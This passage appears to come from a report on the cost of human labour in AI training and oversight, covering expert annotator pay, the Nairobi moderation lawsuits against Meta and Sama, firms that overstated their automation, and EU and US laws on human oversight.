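The $100 matters most in this calculation. MiniMax's data would cost as much as its computing if each sample cost $3.57, which pays for 17 minutes of work at Sama's rate. If each sample took an hour, the data would cost $1.75 million at Sama's rate and $25 million at $180 an hour, a plausible rate for a software engineer. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that a developer can also get samples from another model, in which case human labour may cost almost nothing.

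Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that the whole industry spends roughly $7 billion a year with outside vendors, and expects this to exceed $100 billion by 2030. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, cites investors and insiders who put the labs' spending that year at over $10 billion, most of it by about five companies. The estimates may cover different things, and both are informed guesses at best. By comparison, OpenAI alone expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

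Mercor, an annotation vendor, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. The Information found from financial documents that about 91% of this, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion over the same six months. Even if Anthropic had paid the entire $559 million, that would have added only about 6% to its computing and infrastructure bill. The big labs could therefore afford a large rise in annotators' pay, whereas a university group that trains a model for $360 could not.

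### The market for experts

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for attorneys to help train AI, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

Vendors' revenues have risen with these rates. Scale expected to more than double its sales to $2 billion in 2025, and Reuters put the 2024 revenue of its rival Surge AI at over $1 billion. Mercor, which started in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology companies, has grown fastest. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates its annualised revenue at $35 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. These figures are a recent month's revenue multiplied by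 twelve, and they include the money that goes to contractors. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion.

The advertised rates are not typical earnings. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. That comes to $409 million for the first half of 2026. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. If that number held throughout the period, each earned an average of $525 a week, which is less than 12 hours' pay at $45 an hour.

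Mercor's contractors receive a much larger share of the price than Sama's junior labellers, who took home about 11% of what OpenAI paid. If Mercor doubled its contractors' pay and kept the same profit in dollars, its customers would pay 67% more. On the same split, a lawyer paid $400 an hour costs the customer about $600, 48 times what Sama charged. Experts' pay therefore affects the client's bill more than other annotators' pay does, and experts are also the annotators clients are rushing to hire.

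Many cheaper raters often can't replace a single good one. Suppose an expert picks the better of two answers 90% of the time and a generalist 70% of the time. If the generalists' mistakes are unrelated, it takes a majority vote of nine to match the expert, so an expert who costs less than nine times as much as a generalist is cheaper. On questions where generalists can only guess, adding more of them doesn't help, and the developer has to pay for an expert or go without one.

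Generalist annotators have faced layoffs and lower pay over the past two years. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 of them, a third of its annotation team, while planning to increase its specialists tenfold. That November, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour, then offered them similar work at $16. Scale laid off 200 employees and dropped 500 contractors in July 2025, but this is weaker evidence about generalists because the company had just lost business from Meta's rivals after Meta bought 49% of it.

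This is close to a natural test of whether high wages end human checking. The same few buyers accepted prices dozens of times higher for one kind of judgement while pushing down an already modest price for another. An American generalist at $21 costs far less than a physicist at $170, so the wage can't explain which of them lost work. They differ in how much their judgement improves the model and in whether something cheaper can supply it.

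It is not a clean test, though, because no outside event raised the price of a fixed task. The labs began buying a different product as their models improved, and the price rose because they wanted more of it. The growth of Mercor shows that buyers will pay American professional rates for judgement they value, but not what they would have done if the loaded hourly cost of ordinary preference ratings had risen from $12.50 to $600.

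The expert market is also exposed to wage differences between countries. A civil rights attorney has to know American law, but a physicist in Bangalore can do the same work as one in Boston. Once vendors have found enough physicists, they could compete by hiring them where wages are lower. Mercor forecasts that its gross margin will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% by 2030, 茄子 reports. That would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors, down from about two thirds. The higher margin might come from software sales or from lower pay.

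High pay also came with little job security, and a lab can end this kind of oversight far faster than it can close an office in Manila. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

### Feedback from models

While labs pay more for experts, they have also replaced much human rating with feedback from models. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, constitutional AI, in a 2022 paper. The method starts with a model already trained on human ratings to be helpful, and has two phases.

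In the first phase, the model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. The developer then has it criticise its answer using a written principle, such as one against helping with crime, and rewrite the answer. Training on the rewritten answers makes the model less harmful from the start. In the second phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices train a reward model, as human choices do in ordinary RLHF.

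The method removed human ratings of harmlessness but still relied on people for other work. Staff wrote the principles, human raters supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and people wrote many of the prompts. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models to test whether the method had worked. This shifted human labour from a task whose cost grows with the number of comparisons to tasks whose costs are mostly fixed.

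In 2023, Google researchers compared human and AI feedback for training models to summarise text. Human judges preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment*, from 2024, went further and used no human-written answers in training models to reason through the text of the company's safety rules. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, and its model Claude uses it to generate training examples and rank possible answers.

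Summaries are a favourable case for human evaluation because readers can judge them easily. An AI model that reviews another model's answers learned what counts as harmful in earlier training, so it may share the other model's blind spots. Someone has to read real conversations to notice when a principle leads to bad answers. Katya's next job after her first project ended was roughly this kind of work. She rated a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, for tone and for whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

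Simulated workplaces are another substitute. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of programs such as Excel and Slack where AI agents can practise. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) explains that Mercor's experts write the tasks and scoring rubrics, and the agents attempt the tasks in Deeptune's software. The computer does the repetitive scoring, using criteria that people still set.

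### What the labs disclose

Leading labs say they still use human ratings, but they don't seem to say how many. Anthropic states in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that workers from data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, but it doesn't give the number of workers or hours. The most useful public count is several years old and comes from Meta, which collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023.

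At five minutes each, those comparisons would take about 117,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at Sama's rate or $2.9 million at $25 an hour. Even if lawyers charging $600 an hour had made every comparison, the $70 million bill would have been under 1% of what OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2025. Labs may now collect far more or far fewer ratings.

There is more public information about where the labs are adding human effort. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both increased their use of simulated software and of experts who teach models new things. The difficulty in the title affects oversight as well as training, because someone who can't tell whether an answer is right doesn't meet the competence condition for a real review, whatever their wage.

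### Whether safety work has a buyer

The growth of the expert market might mean that demand for skilled human judgement generally persists even when wages are high. Mercor's chief executive argues this in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), predicting that demand for specialised knowledge will compound as models improve. One reason, according to Depue, is that a model that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to finish it, so the data that supplies the last 1% may be worth more than all the earlier data.

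Foody sells this data and has a commercial reason to be optimistic. He told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its work with Mercor since hackers stole the company's records in March 2026. But 茄子 cites Wired's report that Meta suspended its work with Mercor over the breach, and adds that the work had not resumed by late July. Still, the revenue is real, and it fits Depue's argument better than the idea that labs buy human judgement only while it is cheap.

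Almost all of that argument concerns judgement that makes a product more useful. A rubric for legal drafting, for example, helps a lab sell to law firms. A safety check may instead reveal a reason to delay a release. Like the deployer in the earlier example, a lab that bears only part of the harm could rationally buy too few of these checks.

The history of AI feedback seems to fit this worry, since Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmlessness first and kept paying for ratings of helpfulness. A more charitable explanation is that harmlessness may be easier to put into written rules. Another is that the old method required people to read disturbing material all day, as Sama's labellers did.

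AI labs do pay for some human safety work. According to Lazarus, the records stolen from Mercor included some showing how Anthropic labels safety data. OpenAI hired Sama to help build a filter. Labs have commercial reasons to pay for at least this much, because a chatbot that abuses its users or explains how to make a weapon is bad for business. They have less incentive to prevent failures that are rare, hard to trace or harmful mainly to outsiders.

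AI labs haven't published the share of their human-data spending that goes on safety, but the price of labour is unlikely to limit how much safety testing a large lab does. Five thousand hours of testing by experts at $600 an hour would cost $3 million, which Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure about every hour and a half in the first half of 2026.

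## Cases where offshore labour became costly, contested or visible

Large AI companies can afford to pay much more for human judgement than they usually do. A few disputes provide the best evidence of how they react when the labour gets more expensive, when workers sue, or when customers discover that people are involved. The longest of these disputes began at a moderation centre in Nairobi.

### Facebook moderation in Nairobi

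Meta opened the centre in 2019 with Sama as its vendor, and Daniel Motaung came from South Africa that year to work there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, his lawyers say that Sama advertised the work under titles such as "call centre agents" and didn't warn applicants about disturbing material. Doctors later diagnosed Motaung with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union, and says it did so because he bullied and coerced colleagues.

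Motaung sued both companies in May 2022. Among other things, he wants outsourced moderators to have the same pay scale and health care as Meta's employees, which would largely remove the wage gap for this work. Meta replied that it had never employed him and that a Kenyan court had no power over a company not registered in Kenya.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Meta and concentrate on annotation. It laid off 260 people, by Foxglove's count. Meta gave the contract to Majorel, which had an office in the same city. More than 180 moderators then sued, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. They also alleged that the closure was punishment for organising, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*.

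The court suspended the dismissals. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) says that a judge also called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software, and ordered psychiatric care for them. Foxglove, which supports the moderators, says that Meta then left Kenya entirely instead of keeping the moderators' contracts. Of the five responses, Meta chose to move the work, first to another vendor and then to another country.

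No court has yet decided whether the moderators' claims are true. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that the moderators rejected an offer as too low, while their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. That December a judge declined to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. Both cases could then proceed.

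The moderators expected rulings on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April the court let Motaung's amended petition stand and summoned a Meta director for cross-examination. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the petitioners dispute the director's sworn statement that Meta was not involved in hiring or dismissing moderators. The court had not yet set a hearing date, nearly four years after Motaung sued.

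It seems unlikely that Meta left Kenya because it couldn't afford better pay there. Moderators allege in court papers that they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Closing that gap for all 260 people would have cost about $9 million a year, less than 0.02% of Meta's annual profit.

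A precedent could cost Meta more. If courts everywhere treated Meta as the real employer of its vendors' workers and required equal pay, raising 15,000 reviewers from the Nairobi wage to $19 an hour would cost at most about $520 million a year. Meta could pay that too, but the potential cost gives it a much stronger reason to fight the case than the wages of one office do.

### What happened to the checking after Nairobi

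Meta's moderation work resumed in Accra under Majorel. Wages there don't seem to have been much lower than in Nairobi, where moderators told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month. That is about the most a local moderator in Ghana could receive, according to Teleperformance's figures. Even if total pay in Accra is actually lower, the saving would be small compared with the legal trouble Meta left behind.

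About 150 people moderate in Accra, compared with 260 in Nairobi. Other offices may have taken over some languages, and software some posts, so the difference doesn't show that Meta cut African moderation by two fifths. Foxglove spent about two years looking for the new site, during which outsiders could not tell who was reviewing posts in which languages. Foxglove also reports that managers in Accra warn moderators that Meta could end the contract if they push back. That warning might make moderators slower to object to a 20-second target.

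The trauma could also affect the quality of review. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* (2026) cites clinical assessments of 144 Sama moderators, of whom 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Such symptoms may make it hard to concentrate on videos and judge them carefully. However, no one has linked the assessments to moderators' error rates, and the people assessed may have been worse affected than their colleagues.

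Hiring low-paid moderators in Nairobi had not guaranteed adequate moderation either. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group are suing Meta in Kenya's High Court over hate speech during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. One plaintiff is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that a group of men shot Meareg outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. Sama's centre was open at the time, and one of its moderators describes reviewing videos from the war.

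The petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures, and to pay into a fund for victims. They say Facebook's systems amplified the posts, so more moderators alone might not have saved Meareg. A win for the Ethiopian petitioners would make it more expensive for Meta to employ too few moderators, wherever they are based, whereas labour cases such as Motaung's make it more expensive to employ them in Kenya. The High Court accepted jurisdiction in April 2025, and the case was due back there on 12 November 2026.

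Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. If so, the threat of relocation can hold down the cost of oversight even before a company moves.

### The smart-glasses contract

Sama kept annotating data for Meta after it stopped moderating content. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that Sama's workers were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The footage included people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Britain's data regulator asked Meta for information, Kenya's opened an investigation, and a law firm sued Meta on behalf of American customers.

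Less than two months later Meta ended the contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work, but on 16 April it gave notice of 1,108 redundancies. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, but would not say which ones. Sama said nobody had told it of any failing. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes Meta was punishing workers for talking to journalists.

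A less dramatic explanation is that Meta might have been reducing its vendor contracts in general, as it had announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors for moderation. Meta has not disclosed whether another vendor or a model took over the labelling, or whether the labelling stopped, so it is impossible to say which of the five responses this was, except that Meta did not pay Sama more to continue.

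Wages are an unlikely reason. If all 1,108 people worked on the glasses at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI once paid Sama, their labour would cost $29 million a year, or about $4 for each of the more than seven million pairs Meta sold in 2025. At $40 an hour, it would cost about $13 a pair. A pair sells for around $300 or more, and both labour estimates are probably too high, since some of these people worked on other things.

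Most of the work was labelling raw footage, which is preparation rather than oversight, although one worker says his job also included evaluating the quality of images and audio. Losing this work would slow improvements to the glasses' AI but would not directly leave an existing system unchecked.

In August, 30 former Sama workers sued both companies over this and other labelling. According to Muthoni, documents in the case show that shifts grew from seven hours to nearly eight and a half in January 2026, while the break shrank from 46 minutes to 30. If monthly pay stayed the same, each hour of labour became about 17% cheaper. A vendor under pressure can therefore lower its costs without changing the advertised wage or the number of items the client sends.

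Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights organisation that Mutemi leads, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

### Remotasks leaves Kenya

An online platform can leave a country faster than an office can. Wanga (2024) reports in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* that Remotasks, Scale AI's annotation marketplace, emailed Kenyan users in March 2024 that it was ending operations there from 8 March, without giving a specific reason. Workers also complained that Remotasks closed their accounts just before payday and kept their earnings. The company told CBS News that it paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

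The complaints in Kenya can't fully explain the exit, because Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan that month, according to Gold in Computerworld. Fraud may have been part of the reason. According to an account published by Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers investigate their own industry, the payment service AirTM froze workers' accounts over claims that they had obtained money from Remotasks improperly, though the workers say they had earned it.

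Scale's business continued, so it had moved the work rather than ended it. Much of the platform's work was labelling data such as laser scans from cars, which prepares training data. Some was closer to checking models, but it is unclear how much of that came from Kenya. Scale also runs another platform, Outlier, and could send tasks to people in many other countries within days.

Some of the displaced workers may have kept working under other names. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the trade in annotation accounts and found a WhatsApp group named after Remotasks. Its organiser, who had a Kenyan phone number, offered verified Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A person with another Kenyan number wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him.

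A handful of messages can't show how common this is. The danger for oversight is that a developer who pays for an American's judgement of a medical or legal answer may get someone else's. The buyer of the account could be just as good at the job, but the client would have checked the seller's competence instead.

### Just Walk Out, Presto and Nate

Other controversies concerned how much human work went into products that their makers presented as automated. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers leave without stopping at a till, and use cameras and shelf sensors to work out the bill. The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India reviewed and labelled footage for the system. It said people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's internal target of 50.

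Amazon called this inaccurate. It said staff mainly labelled footage to improve the system and checked only the small minority of visits where the software couldn't determine what a customer had taken. That would make them annotators and overseers. If they reviewed 70% of sales, they were also doing much of the cashier's job, even though the software still proposed the bill.

The disputed figure makes a large difference to the cost. The table assumes three minutes of human time per reviewed visit.

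| Visits reviewed per 1,000 | Cost per visit at $8 an hour | Cost per visit at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 700, reported for 2022 | $0.28 | $1.05 |
| 50, reported target | $0.02 | $0.08 |

A grocer with a 2% profit margin makes 80 cents on a $40 basket. At the higher review rate, American reviewers would cost more than that, before counting any savings on cashiers. At the target rate, Amazon could afford even American reviewers, so it had much more to gain from better software than from cheaper reviewers.

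In April 2024 Amazon said it would remove the system from its larger American grocery shops and offer trolleys that scan items instead. It said customers wanted to see their bill as they shopped. No public evidence connects this partial withdrawal to a rise in Indian wages. The checking in those shops ended when the system was removed. Amazon went on selling the technology to other businesses, including after it announced in January 2026 that it would close its own Go and Fresh shops.

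Presto, the drive-through company, had told investors that its software removed the need for people to take orders. In late 2023 it disclosed that staff in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in January 2025 that the company had misled investors about the human role in taking orders and about its early use of another firm's technology. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's weak finances.

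Presto first changed how it described the product, from one that needed no human help to one that needed no help from restaurant staff. It also said it wanted to automate more of the work so that the software would need fewer people over time. The SEC's order concerned what Presto had told investors and did not require the company to add or remove workers. A worker who corrects the software's draft order before it reaches the kitchen is overseeing an AI system, while one who types in the order is doing the system's work. Presto's overall rate of human help includes both kinds of work, so it can't show how much oversight the company paid for.

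Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any website with AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They allege that the app's true rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. After a storm disrupted that work in 2021, Nate opened another centre in Romania. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in early 2023.

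If the prosecutors are right, Nate had hardly any AI to oversee. The case shows that investors can mistake cheap labour for automation, and that a company will move such labour when it has to. But no checks on an AI system ended when Nate collapsed, so counting the case as a failure of human oversight would exaggerate how much oversight depends on low wages.

### Higher pay without an immediate exit

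Sama raised its moderators' pay before the centre closed. Time magazine, which had exposed conditions there in February 2022, reported a rise of 30% to 50%. That fits an increase from about $1.50 an hour, the lowest wage The Next Web gives, to the $2.20 in later court papers. If Meta paid Sama the same rate as OpenAI, the extra 70 cents an hour would have added less than 6% to Meta's bill.

The centre stayed open for about another year, so a raise of nearly half did not immediately end the work. Motaung's suit, which came between the raise and the closure, seems a likelier cause. Sama may also have had its own reasons for closing the centre. It has since said that it regretted taking on the work, and a vendor can decide that a contract damages its reputation even when the client is content to pay.

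Facebook's American moderators are a clearer example. In 2019, Facebook raised the minimum its American vendors paid them from $15 an hour to between $18 and $22. The next year it agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit by moderators over trauma. The settlement covered about 11,250 people, which came to roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Facebook also promised more counselling and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white. One vendor, Cognizant, left the business, but Facebook moved some work between vendors and continued to buy moderation in the United States.

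In January 2023, after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), Americans who rated Google search results for an Appen subsidiary got a raise from about $10 an hour to at least $14. They kept the work for over a year, until Google ended its whole contract with Appen in March 2024 as part of what it called a review of suppliers. The contract also covered people who had received no raise, so the higher American wage is a poor explanation for Google's decision.

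Only the first of these examples is offshore. Pay may be easier to raise where a company has customers, regulators and a settled legal position than in a country it can leave. Or offshore raises may be just as common but get less attention.

### Disputes at European wages, and the price of a lawsuit

Similar events in Barcelona suggest that the pattern does not depend on low wages. Telus, which moderated content for Meta there, cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 after the contract ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of those workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The main unions agreed to the redundancy terms, but a smaller one is asking a court to cancel the layoffs, which it says were retaliation. Press reports at the time of the layoffs said the work was moving to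 Meta's other sites.

Wages in Nairobi and Barcelona were very different, but in both places many moderators challenged their pay and Meta's contract later ended. This is consistent with retaliation, but Meta had also loosened its content rules in January 2025, and companies also end contracts in places with no lawsuits. Telling these explanations apart would require a list of all Meta's moderation sites, showing which had disputes and when each one closed.

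No list of such cases is public, and the ones journalists cover are a biased sample. Strikes, leaks and sudden closures make the news, but a vendor that negotiates a 10% rise and keeps its contract usually doesn't. Reported cases show that clients move work between countries and that companies withdraw products, but not how often either happens when pay rises without publicity.

Legal risk also rose in most of these disputes, and the sums claimed can far exceed a worker's wages. The 30 workers in the new Kenyan suit want 100 million shillings each, or about $770,000. At Sama's old rate of $12.50 an hour, that sum would buy a client almost 30 years of one worker's full-time labour. The court may award much less or nothing. Still, a company that would have been willing to double everyone's pay could reasonably leave a country to avoid claims of that size.

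## Laws that require human oversight or fix its location

A company that fears lawsuits from its overseers may prefer to have fewer of them. Laws that require human oversight limit such cuts, because a deployer can't respond to a wage rise by removing people it must legally have. But it can still offset the higher hourly cost by having overseers review fewer outputs or spend less time on each, and most oversight laws don't limit either response.

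### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty of human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

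Deployers have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no headcount, pay or location for oversight staff. A German bank could hire a vendor in Nairobi to oversee its loan software if it followed data-protection rules on sending records abroad.

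Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, identifying people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If wages rose, a deployer couldn't drop the second person but could give both less time.

Together, the two articles cover information, competence and power, which are three of the four conditions for a review that is more than nominal. Neither mentions the fourth, time, though a court could decide that "necessary support" includes it.

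Few of the workers described so far would benefit from these duties. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's high-risk list, and robotaxis come under separate EU vehicle rules. Annotators who compare chatbot answers help train a model rather than oversee a high-risk system in use. The duties will mostly affect people like loan officers and recruiters, many of whom already earn European wages.

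### What the EU expected oversight to cost

The Commission's cost estimate comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The total is €7,764 for each AI system, made up of a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400 a year), €500 of software and 27 hours of administration at €32 an hour. The Commission rounded this to between €5,000 and €8,000 a year and noted that the deployer would bear most of the cost.

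A tenth of a full-time job is about 195 hours a year. If a bank's system handles 100,000 loan applications a year, that time allows seven seconds for each application, or two minutes for about one in 17. Giving every application two minutes would take 3,333 hours and cost about €110,000 at the data scientist's rate of €33 an hour. At the $12.50 (roughly €11) an hour that Sama charged OpenAI, the same reviews would cost about €37,000. The official estimate would cover monitoring the system and examining a sample, but not having a person check each decision, even offshore.

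The study acknowledges that the cost depends on what kind of oversight regulators consider meaningful. Its examples range from a person who must approve every rejection of a benefit claim to a driverless car that stops automatically in poor visibility, and one cost figure can't cover both. Most experts at the study's workshop also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Omnibus did not change the wording of a deployer's duty to assign competent overseers, according to Eduverse's *Obligations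 of providers and deployers*.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that European standards bodies have published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the standard for human oversight could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14.

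Until then, it is hard to say how much checking a regulator would demand. Suppose the bank could save €100,000 a year by replacing full reviews with occasional monitoring, and expects a €1 million fine if a regulator finds this inadequate. If the bank considers only money, it will keep the full reviews only if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 10% a year. When reviewers' wages are higher, cutting reviews saves more, so the same threat of a fine is less likely to keep the full reviews in place.

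### Appeals and automated decisions

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users in the EU complain to a platform about a removal, a suspension or a refusal to act on a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on automated means alone. The article doesn't require this for the first decision about a post, so Meta can replace most of its ordinary reviewers with models without breaching it.

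Meta has promised to keep people on appeals over disabled accounts, as one would expect if the law were protecting those jobs. But mistakes in these decisions also annoy users the most, so Meta might have kept people there without a law.

The article also sets no minimum time for a check, which leaves room for very quick ones. If a staff member paid $40 an hour spends ten seconds confirming a model's proposed answer to each complaint, checking a million complaints costs $111,000. At two minutes each, it costs $1.3 million. A court might eventually decide that ten seconds is too little supervision.

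Data-protection law has a similar weakness, though courts have done more to address it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

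Under European regulators' guidance, a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The EU's top court ruled the same year that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

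These rulings give companies a reason to keep some real review when wages rise. Their main limitation is that they come years after the decision, and only if somebody sues. A driver who loses an income has a strong reason to sue, but someone may not know that an algorithm kept a job advertisement from them.

### American rules on location

The leading proposal in the United States is in the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill. It would require the remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers of autonomous trucks to be in the United States, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Remote drivers and assistants would need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle. School buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a human operator on board.

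The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill in detail, but its title is misleading because only the committee had voted. By early November the full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress in January. Davis opposes the bill because of its approach to transport funding. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, wants to base a new bill on it, so the location rule could return.

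The bill covers vehicles that weigh at least 10,001 pounds, carry large numbers of passengers or transport hazardous materials, so most robotaxis fall outside it. Waymo could therefore keep its centres in the Philippines even if Congress passed the bill. The SELF DRIVE Act, a broader bill on autonomous vehicles, had not left the House energy committee by June. Senators were reportedly working on a bill that would cover both trucks and passenger cars.

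It is also unclear which remote assistants the location rule would cover. Sidley says it applies to remote assistants in general. Peters and colleagues list a narrower group, "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", along with remote drivers, fallback drivers and dispatchers. If the narrower reading is right, a company could argue that an assistant who only answers questions performs no part of the driving and can therefore work abroad. Waymo already describes its agents this way.

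The rule would probably cost today's trucking companies very little. Aurora, the only trucking company Senator Markey questioned, already keeps its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania. In a letter to the committee, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) strongly supported the bill and praised its safety standards and warning lights for stopped trucks, but did not mention the location rule. Two of the association's members, Waymo and the outsourcing company TaskUs, would have more reason to object if the rule covered robotaxis.

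If Congress extended the rule to robotaxis, the earlier estimates suggest that moving Waymo's Philippine work to the United States would add about 32 to 57 cents a ride. Waymo could afford that, but the location rule would not require it to keep the same number of agents. With labour at $8 an hour in the Philippines and $30 in the United States, it could keep its spending unchanged by cutting the number of agents on duty from 70 to about 44. All the remaining agents would be in the United States, but cars would wait longer for help.

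A limit on the number of vehicles per person would address this problem. The bill would create an advisory committee of industry, unions, insurers and safety experts to consider such limits for trucks. The limit could affect a company's costs far more than the country where its assistants work. At $36 an hour, one assistant for every 43 vehicles costs 84 cents per vehicle-hour, and one for every ten costs $3.60. Moving the job from a worker paid $8 an hour to one paid $36, at 43 vehicles each, adds only 65 cents.

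### Safety, security and jobs

The best safety argument for American staff concerns emergencies. In August 2026 the Houston trucking company Bot Auto promised to keep all its remote assistants in the United States. These assistants talk to police and firefighters, turn on a truck's hazard lights and can help shut it down at an officer's request, but they don't drive. A Texas police official told FreightWaves (*Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*) that miscommunication or a poor connection could waste valuable time. Seven weeks earlier, the federal road-safety agency had warned developers about driverless vehicles that entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

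This argument supports a narrower rule than the one in the bill. A law could require American staff only for emergencies, which is how Waymo already divides the work. There is less reason to think that agents in America give better routine answers, since the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus worked in Michigan.

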